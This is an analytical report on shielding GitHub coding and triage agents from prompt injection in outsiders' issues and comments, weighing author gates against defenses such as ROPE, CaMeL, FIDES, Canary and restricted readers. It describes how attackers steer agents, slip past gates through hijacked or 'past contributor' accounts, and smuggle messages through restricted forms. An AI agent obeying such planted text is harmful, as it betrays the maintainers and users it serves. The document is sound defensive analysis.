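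On three sets of attacks that differed from the training data, the success rate against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, fell from 17–24% to at most 0.03%. Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks with full access to the model's internals. The success rate of one fell from 51% against the original model to 1.4% against the modified one, and that of another fell from about 48% to under 2%. When the researchers switched off the extra attention term, ordinary attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, so the protection came mainly from that term and not from the labels alone.

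These are strong results, but the training examples made the problem easier than it is for an agent reading bug reports, because only the injected passage was labeled untrusted and the document around it counted as trusted. An application that knew where the injection was could delete it. On GitHub, a stranger's useful steps and hostile instruction may be in the same comment, and the whole comment would go into the untrusted ring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate content in that ring as much as it suppresses attacks. The effect may therefore be close to removing the comment before the model reads it. Their usefulness tests don't settle this, because they used general requests rather than tasks that depend on untrusted documents.

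The four rings also separate text by channel, not by author. A maintainer's comment and a stranger's comment both come from outside, so an application would have to put them in different rings itself. The design allows more rings, so a project could in principle give each of GitHub's integrity levels its own ring, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Checking origin before the agent acts

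Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, leave the model alone and check the values it tries to use. The agent can read everything, but before it sends money, emails someone or changes a file, ordinary code checks where the important details came from. The process has four steps:

1. Before deployment, the operator lists the tools that can change something and the details that could cause harm, such as a payment's recipient.
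2. When a task arrives, a language model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and decides which sources may supply each detail.
3. As the agent works, software records the origin of each text from the platform's own data, ignoring what the text says about itself.
4. When the agent tries to act, the software blocks the action unless each guarded detail appears in full in a permitted source.

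Unlike the four rings, ROPE can tell authors apart if the platform reliably records who wrote each item. If a maintainer asks an agent to install the version that Ana recommends in an issue, ROPE would accept a version number from Ana's account but not one from a stranger claiming to be Ana. As with GitHub's gate, though, the stranger's version number would also pass if Ana's comment quoted it. A wiki page with many authors arrives as one block, and ROPE treats all of it as untrusted unless the platform can trace the whole block to a verified source.

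On AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life, attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent 49.6% of the time. ROPE reduced this to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without ROPE, 36.7% with ROPE, and 18.3% with DRIFT, the best of the competing defenses that also kept attacks rare. Across four models, all now old, attacks succeeded no more than 0.3% of the time with ROPE.

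Ma and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly rewrote its attacks in response to the defense. This raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model but had almost no effect on ROPE. Rewording an attack can change what the agent tries to do, but not which account a payment address came from.

Attackers still succeeded in 51 cases across all the standard tests. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had left the agent to fill in an important detail from text an attacker could edit.

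ROPE blocks some legitimate tasks for the same reason. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treated as untrusted. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE blocked something without any attack, 83 were of this kind.

ROPE wouldn't stop the poolwarden attack either. The user asks for a package without naming one, so the agent has to get the name from the registry. If ROPE rejects names from the registry, the agent can't do the task. If it accepts them, it also accepts "poolwarden", because that name comes from the registry and the false claim only affects why the agent chooses it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still steer an agent among permitted values.

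## What does the agent lose by ignoring outsiders?

A gate that removes strangers' text also removes whatever was useful in it. On many projects that could be a lot, because people without write access open most of the issues.

*How Do Developers Deal with Security Issue Reports on GitHub?* (Bühlmann and Ghafari, 2021) gives the best count of issues by the author's association with the project, the same field that GitHub's gate uses. It covers 249,043 issues from 182 Java projects, downloaded in April 2020.

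| Who opened the issue | Ordinary issues | Security issues |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, members and collaborators | 31.1% | 37.5% |
| Past contributors without write access | 33.7% | 41.5% |
| People with no association | 35.2% | 21.0% |

At GitHub's default minimum, "approved", an agent on these projects would have missed 69% of the ordinary issues and just over 62% of the security issues. At "unapproved", it would have missed 35% and 21%. (The security column covers only public issues with a security label, so it leaves out vulnerabilities that people reported privately.)

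These figures are more than six years old, and nobody seems to have published a newer count of issues and comments across many projects. Researchers who make such a count can mistake insiders for outsiders, because GitHub doesn't show private memberships to the public. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied developers who use Claude Code and classed between 12% and 24% of their pull requests, depending on the group, as the work of outside authors. But in a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the supposed outsiders had merged 94% of their accepted changes themselves, which requires write access. The 69% may be too high for the same reason.

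A maintainer could get a better figure for their own project by downloading a year of issues and comments, using a login that can see private memberships, and counting them by author association. The association should be the one GitHub recorded at the time of each post, because a stranger may later become a contributor. The maintainer would then check what became of a random sample from each group, since many posts don't lead to any change. In Bühlmann and Ghafari's data, projects rejected security reports from people with no association about twice as often as reports from others.

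### Code, discussion and security reports

Occasional contributors write very little of the code. In *More Common Than You Think*, Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa studied 275 popular projects and found that 49% of code contributors had made exactly one commit. Together they made 1.73% of all commits. Their share ranged from 0.01% for the Ruby language to 11.6% for Capistrano.

Many of these single commits were useful. In a sample of 384, about 30% fixed bugs, 19% added features and 29% corrected typos or grammar. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024) found something similar in the Rust project, where 44.7% of commits by one-time volunteers added or fixed functionality. Outsiders also include repeat contributors, since a person can make 50 commits without getting write access.

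GitHub's gate doesn't hide this code once a maintainer has merged it. The agent mostly misses discussion, which is where most outsiders take part. *Three Metrics to Explore the Openness of GitHub projects* (2014) found that on average only 13% of the people involved in a project contributed code, while the rest did things such as reporting problems or commenting.

Some of the most important reports come from outsiders. Andres Freund, who discovered the xz backdoor, had no role in the xz project, so a gate based on roles would have treated his warning like any other stranger's post. In August 2026, the security company Wiz found flaws in the programming language PHP that let an attacker run code on Drupal and WordPress sites without logging in. According to a timeline that Willison quoted, Wiz reported the flaws on August 24, and the PHP team released fixes on October 21. An agent that sorted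 the team's mail and accepted only known senders might have left that report unread.

Maintainers now receive many reports like these. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 23, 2026* (2026) describes open source as awash in bugs found with language models. These reports make a lot more work for maintainers, but many of the people sending them do so responsibly.

### Does a good record predict good work?

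The agent would lose little by ignoring outsiders if their posts were mostly worthless, or if reputation could pick out the good ones. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes an early large test of the second idea. Authors gained reputation when later editors kept their changes and lost it when later editors undid them. Later editors with higher reputations moved the score more.

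Adler and de Alfaro ran the system on the French Wikipedia's history up to July 2006 to test whether an author's low score at the time of an edit predicted that the edit would be short-lived. They counted a score as low if it was in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale, and an edit as short-lived if the next couple of revisions undid at least 80% of it. Precision is the share of low-scoring authors' edits that were short-lived, and recall is the share of all short-lived edits that came from low-scoring authors.

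| Authors included | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Registered authors only | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Registered and anonymous authors | 48.9% | 82.9% |

The second row looks much better because most of the short-lived edits came from anonymous editors, all of whom the system gave a newcomer's low score. GitHub doesn't allow anonymous posts, so the first row is probably the better guide for an author gate. Among registered authors, 5.7% of edits were short-lived, and the rate for low-scoring authors was about four times as high. But more than three quarters of the low-scoring authors' edits survived, and two thirds of the short-lived edits came from authors with better scores.

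Even the second row implies a substantial loss. Adler said in a later talk that low-scoring authors had made 18.1% of the edits. Out of 1,000 edits, a gate that blocked these authors would therefore have removed about 89 short-lived edits and 92 good ones, and let through another 18 short-lived ones.

Adler and de Alfaro weren't sure how much anyone could improve the precision, because many low-scoring authors were good contributors who were new. The system couldn't score newcomers above proven vandals, as the theory of cheap pseudonyms predicts.

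Studies of GitHub also find that past success matters. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the author's past success rate strongly predicted whether a project would accept a pull request, with an odds ratio of 10.13. An odds ratio above 1 means that acceptance becomes more likely as the factor increases. But first-time contributors also had better odds than others after adjustment for the other factors, with an odds ratio of 4.27. A gate that treated every newcomer as a bad risk would have been wrong about this group.

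First attempts are also harder to predict, even though a gate most needs predictions for people with no record. Meijer (2023) built a model to predict whether projects would accept pull requests. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 overall and 0.83 for first-time contributors.

*Good Egg*, a tool from 2ndSetAI, rates people who open pull requests based on their history across GitHub. Earlier versions analyzed a network of contributions, but the current default uses only merge rate, the share of a person's finished pull requests that were merged. People with little or no history are rated "low" or "unknown", and the tool advises maintainers to review the low-rated ones by hand. That is sensible for a person reading pull requests, but an author gate that used the same ratings would exclude people just because there is little evidence about them.

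Merge rates can also mean very little. In Hua's sample, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A score should leave out changes that authors merged themselves, because otherwise anyone could earn a perfect record in their own repository.

Reviewers seem to judge newcomers mainly by how they handle the current contribution. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), the strongest signs of credibility for newcomers using AI were things they did during the review, such as keeping the change focused, providing test results and responding to comments. An author gate can't use any of this because it accepts or rejects text before anything has read it.

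### Nearly everything a gate removes is harmless

Attacks are so rare that even an effective gate removes mostly harmless posts. Suppose a project receives 10,000 posts a year, with 3,100 from insiders, 3,400 from past contributors and 3,500 from strangers, roughly the proportions that Bühlmann and Ghafari found for ordinary issues. Suppose also that five of these posts (an invented number) are hostile, four from strangers and one from a maintainer's hijacked account.

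| Minimum | Hostile, removed | Hostile, shown | Harmless, removed | Harmless, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 4 | 1 | 6,896 | 3,099 |
| unapproved | 4 | 1 | 3,496 | 6,499 |
| none | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9,995 |

Set at "approved", the gate blocks 80% of the attacks, but only 1 in 1,725 of the posts it removes is hostile, a precision of about 0.06%. If strangers posted 400 hostile items instead of four, 94% of the removed posts would still be harmless. The real rate of hostile posts is probably far lower than in this example, judging by the GitHub census of hidden injections.

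"Unapproved" does better in this example because it stops the same four attacks and removes about half as many harmless posts. This advantage depends on the attackers being strangers who haven't already had a contribution merged, even a typo correction.

Many harmless posts are duplicates, thanks or complaints without details, and an agent may work better without them. GitHub Next argues that low-quality content can confuse an agent, and GitHub's *Automated Repository Maintenance* notes that filtering saves money because the model has less to read. But if only a fifth of the harmless posts removed at "approved" would have helped the agent, it would still lose about 1,400 useful posts a year.

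### The loss depends on the agent's job

A gate that admits only the project's own people can block nearly all the questions a support agent on a public forum is meant to answer, along with any attacks, because almost everyone who asks is an outsider. An agent that triages issues would lose nearly as much, since most new issues come from outside the project.

An agent that summarizes feedback can give a misleading summary with no sign that anything is missing. Suppose a program crashes only on Windows, and all its maintainers use Linux. Windows users report the crash 30 times, but the agent sees only the maintainers' posts and reports that the latest version has caused no problems.

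The loss is more moderate for an agent that fixes bugs. A maintainer may have already described the problem, and the agent can run the program and read the code. But it might need an outsider's exact steps for reproducing a crash that happens only on certain machines. The loss is similar for documentation agents, which can learn how the software works from merged code but need users' questions to learn which parts of the manual are confusing.

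A release agent hardly needs input from outsiders. It can build the package, run the tests and write the release notes from merged changes. An outsider might warn that a release is broken, but a person can read the warning and stop the release.

### How much work is endorsement?

Maintainers who have time to read outsiders' posts can recover the useful ones by endorsing them individually. The projects in Bühlmann and Ghafari's study received about five new issues a week on average, with between three and four comments on each. If outsiders wrote 69% of these issues and comments, a maintainer would have about 16 outside posts to check each week, which would take roughly half an hour at two minutes each.

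A project with twenty times as much activity would have 320 posts a week, which would take a maintainer more than ten hours to review. Projects that busy have the most reason to use an agent. If a maintainer has to read every bug report before the triage agent can, the agent saves them little work beyond adding the label.

Endorsing only what a particular run needs would be quicker. According to GitHub Next, each run's summary includes a count of filtered items for each tool and user. A maintainer who asked for a bug fix could see that the gateway had removed three comments, read those three, endorse the useful one and run the agent again. This works for occasional, important tasks but wouldn't help with triage, where every new post is part of the task.

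Maintainers can also start endorsing posts out of habit. At 16 outside posts a week and one attack in every 1,725 posts, a maintainer would see a hostile post about once every two years, after approving many hundreds of harmless ones. By then, they would probably be reading less carefully than when they started. Nobody seems to have measured how often maintainers endorse a hostile post for an agent, so any estimate of this risk is a guess.

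Even a careful reader can't check hidden text, so before anyone endorses an outside post, software should remove any hidden text or show it to the maintainer.

### What gates do to newcomers

A gate makes it harder for newcomers to get help, and they may not know why, because the log that explains the removal is for maintainers. If an agent answers past contributors within minutes and never answers strangers, a first-time reporter may conclude that the project isn't interested. A short automatic reply would at least tell the newcomer that a person has to look at the report first, and ordinary software could post it without giving the report to a model.

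Newcomers already face more resistance than they used to. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites a study which found that merge rates had fallen and that one-time contributors were faring worse relative to others than before. In *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, dparkmit reports that a first pull request used to have a nearly even chance of being accepted, but that the odds are now worse on most projects.

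AI is a large part of the reason. Before coding agents, a pull request usually meant that someone had spent time understanding the project, and maintainers could take that effort as a sign of commitment. Cabunoc Mayes wrote on GitHub's blog that contributions now take less effort to create but no less effort to review. In July 2026, one developer wrote on the Openwall mailing list that they understood the value of training future maintainers by reviewing newcomers' code, but had refused to do it.

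Few projects have written rules for this. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, cite a count of 118 AI policies among 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. The policies they studied try to protect maintainers' attention while keeping a way for newcomers to learn, and these aims often conflict. Some responses don't depend on identity. The maintainers of the networking tool curl stopped paying for security reports after a flood of AI-generated ones. This removed an incentive to submit bad reports without excluding anyone.

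### Vouch

The best-known identity-based response is *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), which Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released in February 2026. A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of people whom somebody has vouched for, and can automatically close issues or pull requests from anyone else. Maintainers add a person by writing "vouch" in a comment, and can "denounce" someone to keep them out. Each project decides what the list controls.

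Getting onto the list is meant to be easy. According to the project's FAQ, quoted in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (Rudra, 2026), newcomers to Hashimoto's own projects need only introduce themselves and explain how they would like to contribute. People on the list can't vouch for others, so someone admitted by mistake can't admit more people to the same project. A later update by mitchellh lets projects name additional people who may vouch, which spreads the work.

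Vouching takes less work than endorsing single posts because the maintainer decides once per person. But the decision covers everything the person writes afterwards, and a polite introduction is weak evidence because an AI agent can write one too.

Denouncing people after they misbehave would catch much less. Raskin and colleagues found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of popular projects had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work. They came from 1,074 authors. Even if every project had instantly shared each author's name after their first such pull request, the projects could have blocked at most the other 712, or 40%. Vouch therefore protects projects mainly by excluding people by default, which also excludes good newcomers until they introduce themselves.

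In the blog post *private open source* (2026), one critic worries that vouching will make communities more uniform and less welcoming, and that once one person has vouched for someone like Jia Tan, everybody else may lower their guard. The FAQ's answer to such deception is that a reviewer still has to approve any code before it is merged. That is reasonable for pull requests, but it doesn't protect an agent that trusts the same list, because a hostile comment can do harm as soon as the agent reads it.

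Projects can also import one another's lists, so newcomers don't have to introduce themselves to each project. But a careless decision in one project can then spread to others. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer combined public lists into a score that gives more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. The next planned step was to use the score to approve contributors automatically. Since stars are cheap, an attacker could create a project, buy stars for it and vouch for their own accounts.

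Vouch also doesn't keep strangers' text away from an agent. It closes a stranger's issue but leaves the text in place, and an agent that starts when an issue is opened may read the issue before Vouch closes it. To use Vouch's list for this purpose, a project has to make the agent wait for the check and keep unvouched text out of everything the agent reads.

### A trial with the gate on and off

Nobody seems to have published a trial that runs the same agent on the same tasks with an author gate on and off. GitHub's logs show how many items its gateway removed, but not whether the agent would have done better with them. A project could find out by replaying its old issues:

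1. Pick 300 closed issues at random from those where a maintainer later merged a fix and a test can show whether the bug is gone. They should be newer than the model's training data, so that it can't remember the answer.
2. Restore the code and the discussion as they stood before anyone began the fix, including each author's association at the time.
3. Run the agent on each issue with the minimum at "none", "unapproved" and "approved", changing nothing else. Repeat each run several times, because a model's results vary.
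4. Count a success when the fix passes the test. For triage, compare the agent's labels with the ones maintainers finally chose.
5. Repeat the runs with hostile instructions added to some strangers' posts, in an isolated copy of the project with fake passwords, and count how often the agent obeys.

Merge rates would be a poor measure of success here. In Hua's study, more than 90% of pull requests were merged within a week regardless of the model, so a better agent had little room to raise the rate.

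Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent fixes 180 of the 300 bugs without a gate and 150 with the gate set to "approved". It fixes 45 bugs only without the gate, perhaps because a stranger had posted the missing steps, and 15 only with the gate, perhaps because a stranger's wrong guess misled it when there was no gate. The gate lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5. With only 50 bugs, the margin would be about 12 points, and the project couldn't tell whether the gate had made any difference.

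GitHub's software already has some of the tools for this trial. One command lists the runs in which the gateway removed something, and another compares two runs. Restoring the old discussions accurately is the hard part, because people edit and delete posts. A maintainer's later comment may also repeat what a stranger wrote, so the agent gets the information despite the gate. The project should keep such cases in the trial because they also happen in normal use.

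Replaying old discussions can't show how many newcomers would stop reporting bugs if an agent ignored them, because the discussions contain only what people wrote at the time. To learn that, a project could switch the gate on and off in alternate months and count how many first-time reporters come back.

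## When is the gate worth its cost?

A strict gate throws away useful posts, and a loose one lets in attacks. To compare these losses, a project can express both in dollars per year, add them up for each minimum level, and choose the level with the smallest total:

total = A × p × D + V

A is the number of hostile posts the gate admits in a year, p is the chance that one of them succeeds, and D is the damage if it does. V is the value of the information the gate removes.

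### Three agents and four settings

In the imaginary project that receives 10,000 posts a year, "none" admits all five hostile posts, as before, while "unapproved" and "approved" each admit only the one from a hijacked account. At "merged" the agent reads no posts, but we assume that hostile text gets into the merged code once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year.

The chance of success depends on the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. The example uses 2%. The other inputs are invented:

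| | Only labels issues | Drafts code for review | Publishes releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one successful attack | $500 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value lost per harmless post removed | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.02 |

If an attack on the labeling agent succeeds, someone has to spend an afternoon fixing labels, while a maintainer spends about half a minute on each issue the agent can't see. The release agent has almost no need to read posts, but an attack on it could reach every user.

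For the drafting agent at "unapproved", the expected loss from attacks is 1 × 0.02 × $20,000, or $400. The gate also removes 3,496 harmless posts worth $0.30 each, or about $1,050, so the total is $1,450. The same calculation for every setting gives these yearly totals, rounded to the nearest $10:

| Minimum | Only labels issues | Drafts code for review | Publishes releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| merged | $5,000 | $3,040 | **$2,200** |
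| approved | $3,460 | $2,470 | $20,140 |
| unapproved | $1,760 | **$1,450** | $20,070 |
| none | **$50** | $2,000 | $100,000 |

One project can therefore have good reason to use three different settings. (These are averages. A project that couldn't survive a hijacked release should count the damage as more than its dollar cost.)

### Which inputs change the answer?

For the drafting agent, the best setting depends largely on how often attacks on its model succeed. It is "none" below 1.3%, "unapproved" between 1.3% and about 11%, and "merged" above that. The 13 models in the test fall on both sides of the 1.3% boundary, so switching models could change the best setting. *Bounded Agents* also cites a benchmark in which attacks on six leading models succeeded 13% to 43% of the time, which would make "merged" the best setting.

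The project would do better without the gate if each post lost to it were worth more than about 46 cents to the drafting agent.

The damage figure has the largest effect on the result. Suppose the labeling agent also had a shell and a route to the publishing tokens, as Cline's agent did, so that an attack could cost $1,000,000. The cheapest setting would then be "merged", at about $7,000 a year, but the agent couldn't label the issues that the gate kept it from reading. If the project removes the shell and the route to the tokens, it can leave the gate at "none" for $50 a year.

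The number of attacks is the least reliable input, because attackers respond to the gate. They will tend to choose the route with the highest expected profit. If a minimum of "unapproved" keeps strangers out, an attacker can get a typo correction merged for less than $100 and then pass as a past contributor. If all four hostile strangers did this, the drafting agent's total at "unapproved" would rise from $1,450 to about $3,050, which is more than its total with no gate.

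"Approved" closes that route but costs $2,470, mostly in lost information. Suppose maintainers check what the gateway removed during important runs and endorse the useful comments. If this recovers two thirds of the lost information's value and takes $300 of their time, the total falls to about $1,390. Endorsing one of the four hostile posts by mistake every year would raise the total to $1,790, still less than with no gate. For an agent that drafts code, "approved" with endorsements is therefore a better choice than "unapproved" once attackers adapt.

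An attacker can also skip posting and instead steal a publishing token or plant files on developers' machines. Once those routes are easier than getting past the gate, a stricter gate adds very little protection for the project.

### Limiting what the agent can do

GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, describes the protections that surround an agent in Agentic Workflows. The design assumes that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't, so it backs up read-only access and declared outputs with further measures:

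- The agent runs in an isolated container, and a firewall limits which internet addresses it can reach.
- Separate programs hold the keys for the model and for GitHub. The agent can use these services through them but never sees the keys.
- The agent's proposed changes wait in a buffer until it has finished.
- Ordinary software then limits their number (for example, to three pull requests) and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses.

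These measures reduce the damage from an attack, whoever wrote the text. For the labeling agent they can replace the author gate, because the worst remaining outcome is a wrong label. The drafting agent also needs a person to review its code, because none of these measures can show whether a change is a good idea.

An agent can read everything a token gives access to even if the token is hidden from it, so the token's permissions also have to be narrow, as the GitLost leak showed.

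The release agent is harder to protect this way because it needs the power to publish to do its job. A project can require a second person to approve each release, and an author gate is a useful addition.

GitHub Next's *Canary* screens the text instead of its author. Three inexpensive models classify each item as harmful or harmless, and the item passes only if at least two label it harmless. On a test set of 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs, the best inexpensive trio missed 4 harmful inputs and blocked no harmless ones.

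Finding no false alarms in 295 items is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, or 100 posts a year in the example, still far fewer than the 6,896 harmless posts that "approved" removes. If Canary did as well on this project as in the test, the drafting agent's total would be about $60, plus the cost of running the models. But the harmful items in the test came from existing collections, so nobody had written them to get past Canary. If attackers got 90% of their posts past it, as they have with some other detectors, the total would be $1,830. A content check is probably worth adding to an author gate, but a project shouldn't rely on the $60 estimate.

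### Tracking untrusted text through a run

Limits on tools apply to a whole run, even if the agent reads nothing hostile. A more precise system tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts only the actions that depend on untrusted data.

Several such systems build on an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text and stores its answers under names such as "summary-1". The privileged model can pass these names along without seeing the answers themselves.

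This leaves a gap, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't make the privileged model use a new tool, but can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

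CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, closes the gap in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anyone reads the notes.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values came from which sources.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the interpreter marks it as coming from the notes.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks whether its policy allows an address from that source. If not, it can ask the user.

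*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes FIDES, a system that lets the agent plan as it goes. Like the system beneath GitHub's levels, FIDES labels data for trust and secrecy, and anything derived from several pieces of data gets the lowest trust and highest secrecy among them. If the agent reads untrusted text directly, the rest of its run counts as untrusted and it loses access to sensitive tools. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in named variables, and a model without tools can answer questions about the text.

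FIDES and CaMeL both stop attacks well but also block a lot of legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models.

| System | Successful attacks | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 152 | 70–99%, depending on the type of task |
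| FIDES, GPT-4o, policies on | 0 | 41–59% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 5 of 622 | 67–71% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 588 | 37.5% |

Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, but that figure is for a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks switched off. It therefore doesn't measure how many tasks are lost under full protection. In a fairer comparison, with the same policies applied to both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1.

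Defenses reduce task completion less for better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, with its policies off. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, averaged over five models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

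Those two models also had the least to gain from CaMeL. Without it, the attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 is safe. Still, a project using a strong model would give up a noticeable share of its completed tasks for protection against attacks that this test barely measured.

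The team also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. One agent can put a summary of hostile text into its request to another, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. This could easily happen if a triage agent described a stranger's issue to a coding agent. Passing outside text through a separate channel stopped all the attacks in the test but lowered performance on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points.

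The designs also differ in how many tokens they use. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a design based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which calls the planning model again at every step.

Neither system fully protects an agent that fixes bugs. CaMeL trusts the initial request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a weakness. If a workflow puts an issue's title into that request, as Cline's did, CaMeL will treat a stranger's words as the user's. And if a maintainer asks an agent to do what an issue says, the instructions have to come from the issue. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes the same difficulty with an agent told to pay a bill by following the directions in a file. Tracking the data shows that the payment details came from the file, but not whether the bill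 is genuine.

### FIDES on a triage agent

Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES for developers in May 2026. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) demonstrates it on a triage agent that reads a public issue containing a hostile instruction. The agent may obey the instruction and read a file of passwords, but FIDES then blocks it from posting private data in public. Once the agent has read the issue, FIDES also blocks it from changing any file unless a person approves.

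A project would need to check the sample's rules and its own tool labels. The sample's rule for comments tests only for secrecy, so a stranger's issue could still make the agent post the stranger's words under the agent's name. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, FIDES treats them as trusted and public.

The sample labels every issue as untrusted, even one by a maintainer. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar optional feature in GitHub's MCP server, which labels issues and files from public repositories untrusted and those from private repositories trusted. Labeling content untrusted regardless of its author is safer than an author gate if an account is hijacked, but it restricts a run that has read only the owner's comments as much as one that has read a stranger's.

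The two approaches could work together. The labels in Costa and colleagues' design can record everyone who may have written a text, so a policy could apply author levels when the agent acts instead of when it reads. The agent could then read a stranger's steps for reproducing a crash, but it would need approval to change a file afterwards. If it had read only maintainers' comments, it could change the file without approval.

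### A restricted reader

The project can also split the work between two agents. One reads strangers' posts but can't change anything that matters, and it passes a short form to the other, which can edit code. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built a bug-fixing agent this way. The form may contain only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. A simplified version might look like this:

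```
stranger's issue
      |
      v
restricted reader: throwaway copy of the code, no secrets, no network
      |
      |   kind of bug:   crash / wrong result / slow / other
      |   file number:   0 to 2047
      |   first line:    1 to 4096
      |   last line:     1 to 4096
      |   reproduced:    yes / no
      v
privileged agent: clean copy of the code, may propose a change
```

The reader can follow the stranger's steps in its throwaway copy and, if the program crashes, report the number of the file where it happened. The privileged agent never sees the stranger's words. Software converts the file number into a name from the project's own list, so the attacker can't invent a file name that contains an instruction.

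In Jacob and colleagues' version, a planner writes three possible repair plans without seeing the issue, and a judge that has seen it picks one by number. The team tested the design on 180 real bug reports with an added instruction to create an unwanted file, and no attack succeeded.

An attacker who controls the reader can still choose what goes into the form. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, a limit that *L3M* (2026) works out for a similar reader. The form above carries 38 bits: 2 for the kind of bug, 11 for the file, 24 for the two line numbers and 1 for the yes-or-no answer. That is about five letters of ordinary text, too little for a useful instruction.

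The limit is higher if the form can list many places in the code. Ten places would raise it to 353 bits, or about 44 letters. For a hidden message to work, the privileged agent would have to decode the numbers into words, which it has no reason to do, but Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to be safe. An attacker could also spread a message over several issues, or signal through how long the reader takes or whether it fails.

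False information is a more practical danger. A stranger could make the reader report a crash in the code that checks passwords, and the privileged agent might then change a check that was working. Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection and don't try to prevent it. Somebody still has to review the change, preferably without assuming that the reported bug exists.

Some useful details, such as an error message or an explanation of why a feature is confusing, don't fit into a form. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) lets a restricted reader return free text only after the user has seen the question, the source and the proposed answer. The user can edit the answer or reject it. This works like endorsement, but a maintainer approves one short answer instead of a whole comment.

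### Do gates encourage operators to give agents too much power?

An author gate has practical advantages over these systems. On GitHub it takes one line of configuration, with no extra model calls and no redesign of the agent, and it logs what it removes. A gate that admitted only the project's own people would also have kept out most of the attacks in the GitHub census.

The objection to the gate is that an operator who trusts it may give the agent a shell, a token with broad access and permission to publish. Meta's Rule of Two encourages this kind of reliance on a filter. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker, or the model's own mistake, can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it. A gate doesn't prevent the model's mistakes, and an attacker can get past it with one hijacked account.

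Nobody seems to have measured whether operators with gates give their agents more power. It seems likely that they do, since making a powerful agent safe enough to use is one of the main reasons to install a gate. The worked example supports the objection in at least one case, because no gate setting made the labeling agent worth running with a shell, and removing the shell made the gate unnecessary.

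An operator should decide what the agent may do, assuming that a hostile post will reach it, before choosing a gate to make that happen less often. If the agent would be unacceptable to run without the gate, the gate isn't strong enough to justify running it.

### Settings for each kind of task

GitHub recommends "unapproved" for triage. The settings below differ because, in the worked example, using "unapproved" for an agent that can only add labels prevents $40 of expected damage but loses about $1,750 worth of information.

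| Task | Minimum | Other controls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label issues or flag spam | none | A fixed list of labels that excludes approval labels; no shell or secrets | Agentic Workflows' own logs, where two triage agents had 72% of the removals |
| Answer questions or summarize feedback | none | Only public data; a limit on replies; software counts the accounts behind each request | The share of issues from outsiders, as of 2020; no trial of the agents themselves |
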